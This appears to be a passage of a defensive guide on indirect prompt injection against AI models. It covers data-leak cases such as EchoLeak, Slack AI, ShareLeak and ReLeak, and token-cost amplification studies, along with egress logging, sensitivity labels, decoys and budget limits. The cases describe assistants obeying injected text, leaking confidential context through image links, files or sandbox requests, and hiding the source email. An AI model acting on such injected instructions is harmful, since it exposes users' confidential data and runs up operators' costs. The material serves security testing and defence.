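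*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack from the finder's side. An email containing injected text arrived in the employee's mailbox. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. The injected text made Copilot include an image in its reply, with confidential text in the image's address. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent that text to the attacker. The attack is called "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click anything, though they did have to ask Copilot something that led it to the email.

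Four safeguards failed along the way:

- Microsoft's injection classifier didn't flag the email, which read like ordinary instructions to an employee.
- A filter that removed outside links and images from replies recognised some ways of writing them and missed others.
- The browser would load images only from a list of approved sites, but a Microsoft Teams service on that list would fetch other addresses on request.
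- Copilot normally names the sources it has used, but the injected text could stop it from naming the email.

Anything in Copilot's context could leak, including the chat history, names loaded at the start, and whatever Copilot had fetched from the employee's mail, Teams chats, OneDrive storage and internal SharePoint sites. Access permissions didn't prevent this, because the employee was entitled to see all of it.

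Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, and Aim Labs knew of none either. Microsoft is better placed to judge, because it could presumably search the records of the last Microsoft service in the chain. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, calls the attack the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, but "real-world" here means that the target was a real product, not that there was a known victim.

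The two sides agreed on severity. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and told customers they didn't need to do anything. Ravia doesn't explain what Microsoft changed, but he writes that, as far as Aim Labs knew, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. If that is right, a customer who reviewed Copilot carefully could have found the three conditions but couldn't have blocked this route for leaking data.

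Ravia wants a narrower name for the central fault, "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source directs the model to trusted data without the user's consent. He compares it to the stack overflow, a memory error that programmers could build a specific defence against once it had a name. The corresponding defence would be a rule that an email from outside the organisation can't direct the assistant to internal documents.

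Such a rule has an advantage over a classifier because software can record where a text came from, while a classifier has to infer the text's purpose. But the rule would also interfere with legitimate work. For example, a supplier who emails the shop to ask it to check an invoice against their contract has a good reason to refer to internal data. Aim Labs also built a commercial product on the idea, and Ravia reports no measurements of how often it blocks such requests.

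### Slack AI

Slack AI searches a workplace's chat messages and answers questions about them. In August 2024 the security company PromptArmor showed that Slack AI could leak messages from private channels. According to PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, an attacker without access to the private channel only had to post in a public one, even if the victim hadn't joined it.

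Willison (2024) explains the example in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*. The victim has an access key in a private channel. When they ask about it, Slack AI finds both the key and the attacker's post, and shows a link with the key in its address. The attack therefore met the same three conditions as EchoLeak, but the key leaks only if the victim clicks the link, which gives them one more chance to notice.

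PromptArmor and Slack disagreed about how serious this was. PromptArmor wrote that attackers could steal anything a user put in a private channel. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* reports that Slack announced a patch one day after PromptArmor's post, and describes the flaw as a way for an insider to send phishing links. Candid.Technology's *Slack AI found vulnerable to prompt injection* notes that Slack considered it intended behaviour for searches to include public channels the user hadn't joined.

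Both descriptions are partly right. The attacker needed a click and an account in the same workspace, which most people wouldn't have. But a large company's workspace can include thousands of employees and contractors, and a private channel is meant to keep messages from most of them. Slack AI had also begun to search uploaded files that month, so text from outside the company might have got in through a document.

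### Leaks by email from public forms

Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes two similar flaws that Capsule Security found, both of which let an outsider get data from an agent by email. ShareLeak affected agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. An outsider could enter text in a SharePoint form to make the agent that processed the form send customer data to the outsider's address. PipeLeak worked the same way through a public form for sales enquiries in Salesforce's Agentforce.

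According to an article on longform.social, Microsoft's safeguards flagged suspicious behaviour in the ShareLeak tests, but the data still leaked. Such an alert helps with the clean-up, but to prevent the leak, the software has to hold the email until the check has finished.

Microsoft received the report on 24 November 2025 and patched the flaw on 15 January 2026, according to Claw Times. MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official record for CVE-2026-21520, followed a week later. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) says Microsoft rated the flaw critical, scored it 7.5 out of 10 and listed it as not exploited. Claw Times also claims that the patch didn't fully stop the leak, but it may have confused the patch with the earlier safeguards, which raised an alarm without stopping the email. Security Boulevard describes the flaw as patched.

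Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described", according to Claw Times, which quotes VentureBeat. That leaves open whether a slightly different form of the attack would have worked. Salesforce also made a broader change, so that its agents now ask a person to confirm emails by default. This protection depends on people reading what they approve, which they tend to do less carefully as requests pile up.

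### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026, the EchoLeak team, now called Cato AI Labs, announced three new zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). Like EchoLeak, each began with an unread email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question. Microsoft's injection safeguards stopped none of the attacks, which differed in how they extracted the data.

The first again used an image, which the browser loaded through Microsoft's Bing service, and Bing passed the confidential text on to an outside server. In the second, Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with confidential text in its address. Microsoft's own servers followed the link while processing the file. Antipov (2026) reports in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that they did so one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file.

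The third attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs small programs in an isolated sandbox. According to Microsoft's documentation, no network traffic could enter or leave the sandbox, but Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* confirms that the researchers' request got out. A reviewer who relied on the documentation would have left this route off the list, so it is worth testing a promised block before relying on it.

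Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. According to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), Microsoft fixed the code interpreter flaw on 17 September, the file flaw on 11 November and the image flaw on 15 November. The image route stayed open for roughly three months after Microsoft knew about it. Microsoft made all three fixes on its own servers. Cato knew of no affected customers, but it can't search Microsoft's records, so this is weaker evidence than Microsoft's own statement about EchoLeak.

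Microsoft first scored the code interpreter flaw 7.4, then raised the score to 8.6. Antipov could not confirm public scores for the other two flaws. Copilot had gained the ability to write files and run code, and each addition created a way for data to leak that a review from the year before might not have listed. The shop should therefore repeat its review whenever a supplier adds a feature, even one that nobody at the shop requested.

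### Disputes over severity

The scores in these cases come from CVSS, a standard scale that rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. A flaw scores lower if the victim has to do something for the attack to work. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) disclosed a Copilot flaw of the same name in June, which could take emails, meeting details and login codes after one click. The Next Web reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical but that it scored only 6.5 because of the click. ShareLeak, which needed no click, scored 7.5.

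Requiring a click offers little protection when an attacker can write to many people. If 100 employees receive a link and each independently has a 3% chance of clicking it, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. An organisation should therefore not dismiss a flaw just because its severity score assumes a click.

The researchers who find a flaw and the vendor can also disagree about what the victim has to do for an attack to work. In April 2026, Noma Security disclosed GrafanaGhost, a flaw in the AI assistant of Grafana, a program for monitoring computer systems. SiliconANGLE's *‘GrafanaGhost’ vulnerability allowed for silent data exfiltration through AI workflows* (2026) reports Noma's view that data could leave without user approval or any visible sign. Joe McManus, security chief at Grafana Labs, told CyberScoop that the company disputed the "zero-click" label,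 and told SecurityWeek that a successful attack would have needed significant user interaction.

According to daily.dev's *Grafana patches AI bug that could have leaked user data*, Noma replied that the attack took fewer than two steps and showed the user no warning, while Grafana maintained that its assistant did warn users. Both companies agree that the image-display code had a fault and that Grafana fixed it. Each had a reason to prefer its own version, since Noma sells AI security and Grafana sells the affected product. A full screen recording of one attack would probably settle their remaining disagreement.

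### Measuring leaks in a test

The cases above show that leaks can happen, but none of the people who found them reports how often an attempt succeeds. Controlled tests can measure this, as Ye and colleagues did with their agent and its file of secrets. Their rates apply to one setting with one way for data to leave, so the shop needs its own figures.

The set-up is the same as for a rule-override test, but each invented document contains a unique marker. The tester counts a leak only if a marker reaches a mailbox or server they have set up outside the application. If a marker arrives during the baseline run, which has no injected text, the application can leak data without an attack.

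It helps to record how far each attempt gets. Suppose the tester asks 500 questions. The assistant retrieves the injected email in 200 cases, tries to send something out in 12 and succeeds in three. The leak rate is 0.6% of all questions but 1.5% of those where the assistant retrieved the email. If the shop improves its search so that the assistant finds the email every time, the overall rate could rise to 1.5% although the model hasn't changed. The controls on outgoing data stopped nine of the 12 attempts to send something out, and the tester should find out which controls did so.

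A test that stopped when the conversation ended would have missed ReLeak's second route, so the tester should leave the receiving server running for at least an hour afterwards, and longer if the shop's software processes files overnight.

### Checking outgoing requests, links and images

The host application should log every request that the assistant makes or causes, with the time, the session, the destination and the full address. If the staff assistant normally contacts 12 sites, a request to a thirteenth is worth checking.

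A list of approved destinations would stop a simple request to an attacker's site, but EchoLeak and ReLeak's image route got around such lists by going through a trusted Microsoft service that passed the request on. The list should therefore exclude any service that fetches other addresses on request. For sites still on the list, software can check whether the requested address contains text from the context.

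A stricter rule, which avoids most of this checking, is that the application never loads an image whose address the model wrote. It inserts the images it needs, such as product photos, from its own catalogue. It can also remove outside links or show them as plain text with the whole address visible. This is less convenient for users, and one in a hurry may still copy a bad address into the browser. The filter should run on the finished page, after the software has turned the model's text into links and images, because EchoLeak got past a filter that missed some ways of writing links and images.

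A company can see requests from its employees' browsers in its own network records, but the requests in ReLeak's second route came from Microsoft's servers and would not appear there. Before buying such an assistant, a company should ask whether the supplier logs these background requests and whether customers can see the logs.

### Sensitivity labels

A sensitivity label marks a document as, for example, public, internal or confidential. Labels help limit leaks from injection if the software carries them along with the data. When the staff assistant reads a confidential contract, everything it writes afterwards in that session is labelled confidential too. Before sending anything out, the host application checks whether the label allows it to go to that recipient. It would refuse to email confidential text to an unknown address, and it would treat loading an outside image as sending data.

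A summary or translation keeps the label, whereas it can get past a filter that looks for copied words. The model can't remove the label because the host application stores it separately from the text. But labels spread quickly to unrelated text. Once the assistant has looked at one contract, it can't send a customer an answer about tent sizes in the same session. Starting a fresh context for each task limits this.

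A second label can record whether the assistant has read text from outsiders during the session. The shop can then hold a message for approval only if the session includes both confidential material and outside text. Suppose the assistant writes 300 emails to customers in a week after reading something confidential, and 120 of them after also reading outside text. Staff would have to approve 120 emails instead of 300. The other 180 could still contain a confidential detail that the model included by mistake, so the shop may want to spot-check some.

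All of this depends on correct labels. If someone saves a contract without one, the software will treat it as harmless, so labelling documents "confidential" by default is safer.

### Decoy records

A decoy record is an invented document, customer or password. Unlike a genuine text with a canary string in it, a decoy is entirely fake and no legitimate task would use it, so any use is suspicious. The shop could store a fake access key in the support mailbox and raise an alarm if anyone tries to log in with it. It could also add an invented customer with an email address that the shop controls. If the shop leaves this customer out of its own mailings, a message to the address suggests that someone has copied the records.

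Decoys can reveal a leak through a route nobody knew about, but only if the attacker takes one. If ten of the shop's 10,000 customer records are decoys, a thief who copies the whole list gets all ten, but a leak of 20 records chosen at random has only about a 2% chance of including one. A fake key works better against an attacker looking for passwords, provided the assistant retrieves it.

The alarm should go off when a decoy leaves the application or someone uses it, not each time the assistant reads it. An employee who asks for all customers in Leeds may get an invented customer record by accident. Decoys alone give no protection, since the real data may have left in the same message.

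### Which checks would have caught each case

The table gives a judgement based on the published descriptions, not the results of a test.

| Case | Log or list of outgoing requests | Limits on links and images | Labels that follow the data | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak and ReLeak's image route | Only if the check recognised that a trusted service was passing the request on | Yes, if the page loaded no images from addresses the model wrote | Yes, if loading an image counted as sending data | Only if Copilot retrieved one |
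| Slack AI | Yes, for a click on a link to an unknown site | Yes, if Slack removed outside links | Yes, if showing an outside link counted as sending data | Yes, if the attacker tried a fake key |
| ShareLeak and PipeLeak | Yes, if the agent could email only known addresses | No | Yes | Only if the email included one |
| ReLeak's file route | Yes, but only on Microsoft's servers | Yes, if the limits covered saved files | Yes, if background requests counted as sending data | Only if the file included one |
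| ReLeak's code route | Yes, at the edge of the sandbox | No | Yes, if the sandbox kept the labels | Only if the code sent one |

Labels have the widest coverage, but they take the most work, and in three of the five rows they work only if someone has recognised that a particular step sends data. The shop could set up limits on images and a list of permitted email recipients much more quickly, and these would cover two of the most obvious ways for data to leak while the shop sorts its documents.

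### What to do after a leak

The shop should first block the route through which data leaks, for example by turning off the assistant's outgoing mail. It then has to find the injected text and remove it from every source the assistant searches. If the text came by email, other employees may have received it too, and their assistants could retrieve it weeks later. Investigators should keep a copy of the text where no assistant or preview software can process it.

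The log of what the assistant read shows the most that could have leaked. A web address that carried data to the attacker may contain only one sentence, but if the full request isn't in the log, the shop has to assume that everything in the context leaked. A short context leaves far less to investigate, for example two customer records instead of 200.

The shop should revoke any leaked passwords, access keys, login sessions and shared links without waiting to learn whether anyone has used them. One-time login codes expire by themselves, but an attacker may have used one within minutes, so the shop should also check recent logins. If an address or a contract price has leaked, the shop can't revoke it and can only tell the people concerned.

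Customers whose data leaked may need a warning about fraudulent messages that mention their real orders. The shop's contract with its supplier may require it to report that the supplier's prices leaked. Data protection law may also set a deadline for reporting the leak. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, requires a company to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The shop should check the current rules for each country where its customers live, preferably before a leak happens.

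If the fault was in a supplier's product, the shop should ask the supplier whether its records contain any requests from the shop's account. A general statement that the supplier knows of no affected customers is less useful, because the supplier may not have checked.

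## Measuring how far injected text can raise token costs

An injection can raise the operator's bill without leaking anything or making the answer worse. Published increases range from less than 3 times to more than 14,000 times. Most of that spread comes from what the researchers counted and which baseline they chose, so interpreting a figure requires knowing what the provider bills for.

### What makes a bill grow

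The bill for a task depends on how much text the model reads, how much it generates and how many steps it takes. The host application sends the whole context again at every step, and the provider bills for all of it each time, so a tool result that arrives at the first step is billed again at every later step.

Providers usually charge more for text the model generates than for text it reads. Generated text includes the answer, the tool calls and any reasoning tokens. *OVERTHINK* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) quotes prices for GPT-5.5 Pro of $60 per million input tokens and $270 per million output tokens, a ratio of 4.5. Extra steps raise both costs because the model reads the context again and generates more text at each step.

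### Injection, stolen keys and direct requests

Someone who steals the shop's access key can run up similar bills by calling the provider directly, without using the shop's assistant. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) excludes stolen keys. The attacker in that study has no key and never calls the model, but controls the results of a tool that the victim's agent already uses.

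An attacker can also send the assistant many requests, or unusually expensive ones. Zhang and colleagues report that researchers in *ThinkTrap* (2026) used their own requests to draw very long outputs from commercial models. In this kind of attack, the costly requests come from the attacker's own accounts, whereas in an indirect injection they come from ordinary customers.

### Why long sessions cost so much

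Suppose the first prompt has *P* tokens, each tool return adds *T* tokens on average, and the host application keeps every return in the context. The first call then uses *P* input tokens, the second *P* + *T*, the third *P* + 2*T*, and the *N*th *P* + (*N* − 1)*T*. Since 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*N* − 1) equals *N*(*N* − 1)/2, the total input over *N* calls is:

*N*·*P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 · *T*

The table applies this formula to a first prompt of 1,000 tokens, at an illustrative price of $5 per million.

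| Average tool return | Calls | Total input tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4 | 6,400 | $0.03 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 28,000 | $0.14 |
| 400 | 20 | 96,000 | $0.48 |
| 4,000 | 20 | 780,000 | $3.90 |

Making the tool returns ten times longer multiplies the cost by about 4, and making five times as many calls multiplies it by 15. Doing both multiplies it by about 122. In the most expensive session, the tool returns total only 76,000 tokens, but the model reads each of them ten times on average.

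Zhang and colleagues observed this repeated reading in a small experiment in which an agent searched for a document in four model calls. When the search tool added 400 tokens of filler to only the first result, each later call used about 400 extra input tokens. When it added the filler to every result, the later calls used 404, 812 and 1,214 extra input tokens. The total of 2,430 is close to the 2,400 that the formula predicts. The agent found the right document every time, so a user would have had no reason to complain. The counts with filler in every result come from a single session, but they follow directly from how the software assembles the context.

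Many providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which is called caching. Only 77,000 tokens in the 780,000-token session are new. If repeated text cost a tenth of the normal price, that session would cost about $0.74 instead of $3.90, and the shortest session about $0.013 instead of $0.032. The amplification would fall from 122 to 56. Costs calculated at full list prices are therefore upper limits for an application that benefits from caching.

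The formula leaves out the text the model generates, which is often part of the context at later steps. It therefore underestimates the token cost of sessions in which the agent writes a lot.

### Hard problems in retrieved text

An injection can also make a single answer expensive. In work first released in February 2025 and revised in 2026, Kumar and colleagues put irrelevant problems that take a lot of work to solve into documents that an application retrieves. The model worked on these problems in its reasoning, then answered the user's question as usual.

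The largest increase was for OpenAI's o1 model on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. Its average number of reasoning tokens rose 46-fold, from 160 to 7,440, and every answer stayed correct. The next table shows o1's results on all five question sets. The cost estimates use the published token counts, with generated tokens costing 4.5 times as much as input tokens. The baseline is the same questions without the injected problem.

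| Questions | Reasoning tokens without attack | With attack | Rise in reasoning tokens | Estimated rise in cost | Accuracy without and with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46 times | 34 times | 100%, 100% |
| FreshQA (current facts) | 570 | 7,150 | 13 times | 4 times | 91%, 95% |
| Object placement | 720 | 7,320 | 10 times | 8 times | 34%, 30% |
| Team allocation | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6 times | 6 times | 56%, 64% |
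| Murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6 times | 5 times | 74%, 72% |

The attack raised the total to between 7,150 and 7,710 reasoning tokens on every set. The ratios differ mainly because the ordinary questions needed different amounts of reasoning. The record ratio of 46 comes from the easiest questions, for which the model used very little reasoning without the attack.

The FreshQA row also shows that a rise in reasoning tokens can overstate the rise in cost. Reasoning tokens rose 13-fold, but the whole answer cost only about 4 times as much, because these questions came with more than 7,000 tokens of web text, which the operator pays for with or without an attack.

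Eight other models showed the same pattern, with increases of at least 13 times on SQuAD. The paper reports a 36-fold increase for o4-mini on SQuAD, but its counts of 390 and 3,310 tokens give a ratio of 8.5. The SQuAD and FreshQA baselines were probably swapped, because exchanging them roughly reproduces both published ratios.

Most answers stayed correct, so an operator can't count on wrong answers to reveal the attack. Claude 3.7's accuracy on the murder mysteries did fall from 80% to 66%, and Grok's on SQuAD fell from 100% to 90%. But the first drop is only seven questions out of 50, and accuracy rose in some other tests, so much of the change is probably chance.

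Newer models didn't resist the attack better. On FreshQA, o3-mini and GPT-5 both used about 560 reasoning tokens without an attack. Under attack, o3-mini used 2,180 and GPT-5 used 3,610. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, used about 3,900 tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7.

For the outdoor shop, the number of added tokens is more useful than the ratio. An ordinary answer about the jacket uses 2,000 tokens. If a review added about 7,600 tokens, as the injected text did for o1 on SQuAD, the answer would use about 9,600, or 4.8 times as many. At the shop's flat price of $5 per million tokens, 5,000 such answers would cost about $240 instead of $50. The 40-fold increase in the shop's earlier example would take a much harder problem or many more steps.

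### Coding agents

Kumar and colleagues also tested three coding agents. They put the problems in the code, in the project's README file, or in a skill, which is a set of instructions that a user installs to help an agent with a particular kind of task. Problems placed in skills had the largest effect. The baseline in the table is the average of runs without injected text.

| Agent and model | Reasoning tokens | Rise | Output tokens | Rise |
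|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 186 to 795 | 4.3 times | 2,657 to 9,929 | 3.7 times |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.5) | 225 to 622 | 2.8 times | 2,495 to 10,545 | 4.2 times |
| OpenCode (Kimi K2.6) | 722 to 9,175 | 12.7 times | 182 to 389 | 2.1 times |

The software that the agents wrote passed all its tests in every condition. The paper's abstract gives an increase of up to 17 times for coding agents, but the highest average in its detailed results is 12.7 times.

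The attack added roughly 7,000 to 9,000 tokens to each of the three agents' combined reasoning and other output. Reasoning tokens alone rose least in Claude Code and by far the most in OpenCode, which did most of the needless work in its reasoning. The agents also wrote extra files to solve the irrelevant problem. Claude Code did most of its needless work in these files, and its non-reasoning output grew by about 8,000 tokens. An operator who monitors only reasoning tokens would miss most of the increase in Claude Code.

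The same correction applies to the other places where Kumar and colleagues put the problems. Claude Code's reasoning grew by a factor of only 1.4 when the problems were in a README file and 1.1 when they were in code. Kumar and colleagues call these increases negligible, but Claude Code's output still more than doubled in both cases.

*SkillBloat* (2026) also used malicious skills against coding agents, but searched automatically for the versions that wasted the most tokens. One extremely simple task in Codex with GPT-5.5 cost $0.21 normally and $5.41 under attack, about 26 times as much. The largest token increase for any task was 76 times. The best results averaged between 5.4 and 10.2 times across four combinations of agent and model, presumably compared with the same tasks using the original skills.

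### Tool results that prolong a session

In the largest published ratio, from Zhang and colleagues, a session's total input was 14,293 times the input of its first call. They ran 243 sessions, 35 of them harmless, with six families of models. In most of the attacks, one of the agent's tools returned long results that encouraged the agent to keep calling the tool.

The dollar costs were much less dramatic. Zhang and colleagues could calculate them for 78 sessions from a slightly larger set of 256. They multiplied token counts by the providers' list prices, so the figures don't come from invoices. The most expensive of the 69 attack sessions cost $3.40, and the median was about $0.72. The most expensive of the nine harmless sessions cost $0.025.

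The first call is a misleading baseline because an agent's first prompt can be very short. In an invented example, a session's first call has 100 input tokens and its 30 calls use 1,429,300 in total, a ratio of 14,293. If the developer adds 2,000 tokens to the system prompt, the session uses 60,000 more tokens and costs more, but the ratio falls to about 709 because the first call now has 2,100 tokens.

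Harmless sessions also score highly on this measure because any agent that takes several steps reads its context several times. Different comparisons within the same study therefore produce very different results.

| Comparison in *Persistent Billable State* | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Largest attack session: total input against its own first call | 14,293 |
| Largest harmless session: total input against its own first call | 209 |
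| Most expensive attack session against most expensive harmless session | 136 |
| Median cost of attack sessions against median cost of harmless sessions | 51 |
| Attack against harmless session, both with four steps | 0.88 to 1.31 |

The cost comparisons in the third and fourth rows are closest to what an operator wants to know, though the harmless sessions had a different task from the attack sessions. The last row comes from a separate test on two providers' services, in which every session had exactly four steps. The attacks in that test raised the cost by at most 31%, and one cost less than the harmless session. These costs account for caching, which also lowers them.

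A tool that can't prolong the session can't add much to the bill unless it returns very long outputs. This fits the main results, where amplification had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of steps across 24 combinations of model and attack. The simplest attack had a median amplification, relative to the first call, of 5,778 on GPT-4o and 107 on GPT-4o mini.

Results also varied a lot between repeated runs. One attack on Llama 3.3 had a median of 1, so at least half of its 11 sessions used no more input than their first call, but the largest session used 2,436 times as much as its first call. A tester who ran this attack only three or four times could easily have concluded that it was harmless.

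### Comparing the headline figures

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) replaced an agent's tool server, the software that provides its tools, with a malicious version that still delivered the right result in the end. They compared the number of output tokens the model generated per task with each server. On one set of tasks, Mistral Large generated an average of 87 tokens with the original server and 57,255 with the malicious one, a 658-fold increase.

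The 57,255 tokens were the fewest used under attack in any of the 12 combinations of model and task set. The most was 90,298, used by a model called Seed-32B, but it normally used 950, so its ratio was only 95. An operator would have paid for more tokens in the case with the much lower ratio. All of these tests ran in a simulator with prepared tool results and tasks that normally needed only one tool.

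Zhou and colleagues ran the models on their own hardware, so they could also measure effects that don't appear on a provider's bill. For Llama 3.3, the energy used on one task set rose from 5.6 to 3,159 watt-hours. Unrelated work on the same machine ran at about half its normal speed on average. A company that hosts its own model would therefore pay for more electricity during an attack, and its service would be slower for everyone.

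In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Feng and Wang (2026) added a malicious skill to a real installation of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and paid providers' normal charges. The skill made the assistant go through needless checks before it returned a result. The abstract gives an increase of 6 to 7 times over a normal request, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the revised results, which cover three models, total input was 2.7 to 16.4 times that of a normal request.

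| Model in *Clawdrain* | Normal request | Most expensive attack | Rise in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.019 | $0.286 | 14.8 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.008 | $0.023 | 2.9 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.187 | $1.011 | 5.4 times |

The attack added the most dollars with Claude, although Gemini had a much higher ratio. Claude also failed to return the expected result in that run, so the user would have paid a dollar without getting it. These costs don't include caching discounts, which could have been large because about 91% of Gemini's input under attack was repeated text.

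These ratios are probably so much lower than the simulator's for two reasons. A normal OpenClaw request already used between 13,000 and 61,000 input tokens, so the baseline was large. The agents also sometimes wrote a short script to do the needless work, which generated far less text than the attack was meant to cause. Nearly all of Gemini's increase came from rereading the context, and its output never exceeded 1,273 tokens.

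Zhang and colleagues also cite a 142-fold increase from *Overthinking Loops in Agents* (2026), in which tools caused an agent to loop. They don't name the baseline, so this figure can't be compared with the others.

| Work | Highest figure | What it counts | Baseline | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 46 times | Reasoning tokens per answer | Same questions without injected text | A document that the application retrieves |
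| Dong and colleagues | 16.4 times | Input tokens per request | A normal request | A skill that the user installs |
| *SkillBloat* | 76 times | All tokens for one task | Presumably the original skill | A skill that the user installs |
| *Overthinking Loops in Agents* | 142 times | Tokens | Not named by Zhang and colleagues | Tools |
| Zhou and colleagues | 658 times | Output tokens per task | Same tasks with the original tool server | The whole tool server |
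| Zhang and colleagues | 14,293 times | Input tokens per session | First call of the same session | The results of connected tools |

Some of these attacks require more access than others. Kumar and colleagues' result is the most relevant to the shop's customer assistant because anyone can write a product review. To attack through tools, someone would have to take over a service that the shop has connected or persuade the shop to connect a malicious one. This is harder, but the shop's checks on customers' text would do little to prevent it.

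### Measuring an application's own exposure

The shop can calculate a worst case from its settings, without any attack text. Suppose its assistant can make at most 12 model calls per question, the first prompt has 1,500 tokens, each tool return has at most 3,000, and the model can generate at most 4,000 per call. If everything stays in the context, each call adds at most 7,000 tokens to the input of every later call. The total input is then at most 12 × 1,500 + 66 × 7,000 = 480,000 tokens. With 48,000 generated tokens, the question costs at most $2.64 at the shop's flat price, or 264 times as much as the ordinary answer.

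This only works if the limits cover everything the provider bills. Khan (2026) warns in *Token Budgets* that a limit on output tokens may not cover hidden reasoning tokens. If it doesn't, the true worst case is higher. Without a limit on the number of calls, the shop can't calculate a worst case from its own settings.

The tester then measures how close an injection can get to the worst case. This test can use the same copy of the application as the test for rule overrides, but with a separate provider account and a low spending limit. The tester runs the application with and without injected text and records for each run the input, output and reasoning tokens, the number of calls, the price and whether the answer was correct.

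The baseline should be the same question without the injection, since a harder question can raise the cost by itself. The tester should also report the median, the largest value and the share of runs in which the cost at least doubled. Suppose an ordinary question costs one cent, and the injection raises this to $1 in 2% of runs and has no effect in the rest. The median stays at one cent and the maximum is 100 times higher, but the average rises to 2.98 cents. For 5,000 questions, the shop would pay about $149 instead of $50.

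### Real bills

Accidental overruns are well documented. Khan collected 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overran their budgets, each supported by a public report on GitHub. Khan introduces them as software failures, such as a loop of retries that costs thousands of dollars before anyone notices. The collection shows that the problem recurs in many independent projects, but not how common it is, because Khan looked for cases where it had happened and could include only those reported publicly.

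Evidence of deliberate attacks is much weaker. The amplification studies measured costs in the researchers' own test set-ups, so they don't show that an injection has raised a real victim's bill. Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, write that attackers have used prompt injection to exhaust other people's OpenClaw quotas. But they name no victim, date or amount and cite no source, so this isn't a confirmed incident. They also mention, again without a source, a simple query that cost several hundred dollars because the model kept fetching the same file, but that case apparently involved no attacker.

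The lack of a confirmed case in these works is weak evidence of how often such attacks happen. An invoice shows how many tokens a company used but not why, and a faulty retry loop can use as many tokens as a loop caused by injected text. A company that sees a high bill may fix the loop without checking the text the agent read.

To confirm an injection, the company would need the suspected text and a log of the sessions in which the model read it. It could then repeat the questions from those sessions with and without the text, under a spending limit. If the extra cost occurs only when the text is present, the text caused it. Someone would still have to judge whether the text was an attack, because a long and badly organised web page can also make an agent use more tokens.

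## Detecting and capping runaway costs

Replaying a suspicious session can explain a high bill, but only after the money is spent. The operator has to notice and stop unusual spending while it happens. Content checks that catch broken rules and leaks are little help, because the injected text can look harmless and the answer can be correct. Limits on prompt size, number of steps and spending work whatever the text contains, though they can also interrupt legitimate tasks.

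### Why content filters miss wasted work

The problems that Kumar and colleagues planted in documents were ordinary calculations and usually left the model's answer intact, so a check on its replies or actions would find nothing wrong. They also ran the commercial detector Lakera Guard, GA Guard and the open Llama Guard on the incoming text, and none flagged the attack. Lakera Guard had done well in the test by Waibl and colleagues, but that test used the kind of prompts that users type.

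They also tried two ways of cleaning retrieved text before the answering model read it. In one, GPT-4o kept only the parts relevant to the user's question. In the other, a model paraphrased the text. The attack had two versions, one that fits any document and one tailored to the facts of a single document.

| Defence | Attack | Reasoning tokens | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 540 | 60% |
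| None | Generic | 3,710 | 100% |
| Filtering | Generic | 3,030 | 0% |
| Filtering | Tailored | 450 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | Generic | 250 | 50% |
| Paraphrasing | Tailored | 820 | 40% |

Filtering removed the extra cost of the tailored attack but also much of the information the model needed. (The paper's text gives 40% correct answers for this case, not 30%.) Filtering failed completely against the generic attack. The model still did the needless work, and its replies were entirely about the planted problem, which users would at least notice.

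Paraphrasing did better, although the tailored attack still used about 1.5 times the normal number of reasoning tokens. The accuracy figures are rough. They are all multiples of 10%, which suggests a small sample, and they show accuracy rising from 60% to 100% under attack, which is unlikely to be a real effect, so the fall to 50% with paraphrasing could be chance. Both defences also need an extra model call for every question, which the operator pays for even when nobody attacks.

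Kumar and colleagues suggest, but did not test, setting the amount of reasoning in advance, based only on the user's question. Some providers let developers choose an effort level, and a question about the fit of a jacket needs very little reasoning. If retrieved text could influence the choice, an injection could raise the effort level.

### Four limits in the host application

Zhang and colleagues put four limits in the host application, which checks them before it sends the model another prompt. They tested strict, moderate and relaxed settings. The figures below are the moderate settings.

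**Prompt size.** The session stops if one call has more than 20,000 input tokens, or all calls together have more than 50,000.

The host measures how much the prompt has grown since the previous call and stops the session if the growth is over 10,000 tokens. It also stops the session if the growth is over 2,000 tokens and more than three times the size of the session's first prompt. The 2,000-token minimum prevents false alarms in sessions that start with a tiny prompt.

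The agent can take up to five steps in a row that use tools, with at most three tool calls per step and 15 per session.

A spending limit stops the session once its calls have cost more than $0.10 at list prices. This limit also covers generated text. A call's cost is available only afterwards, so the host can block the next call but not the one that crosses the limit.

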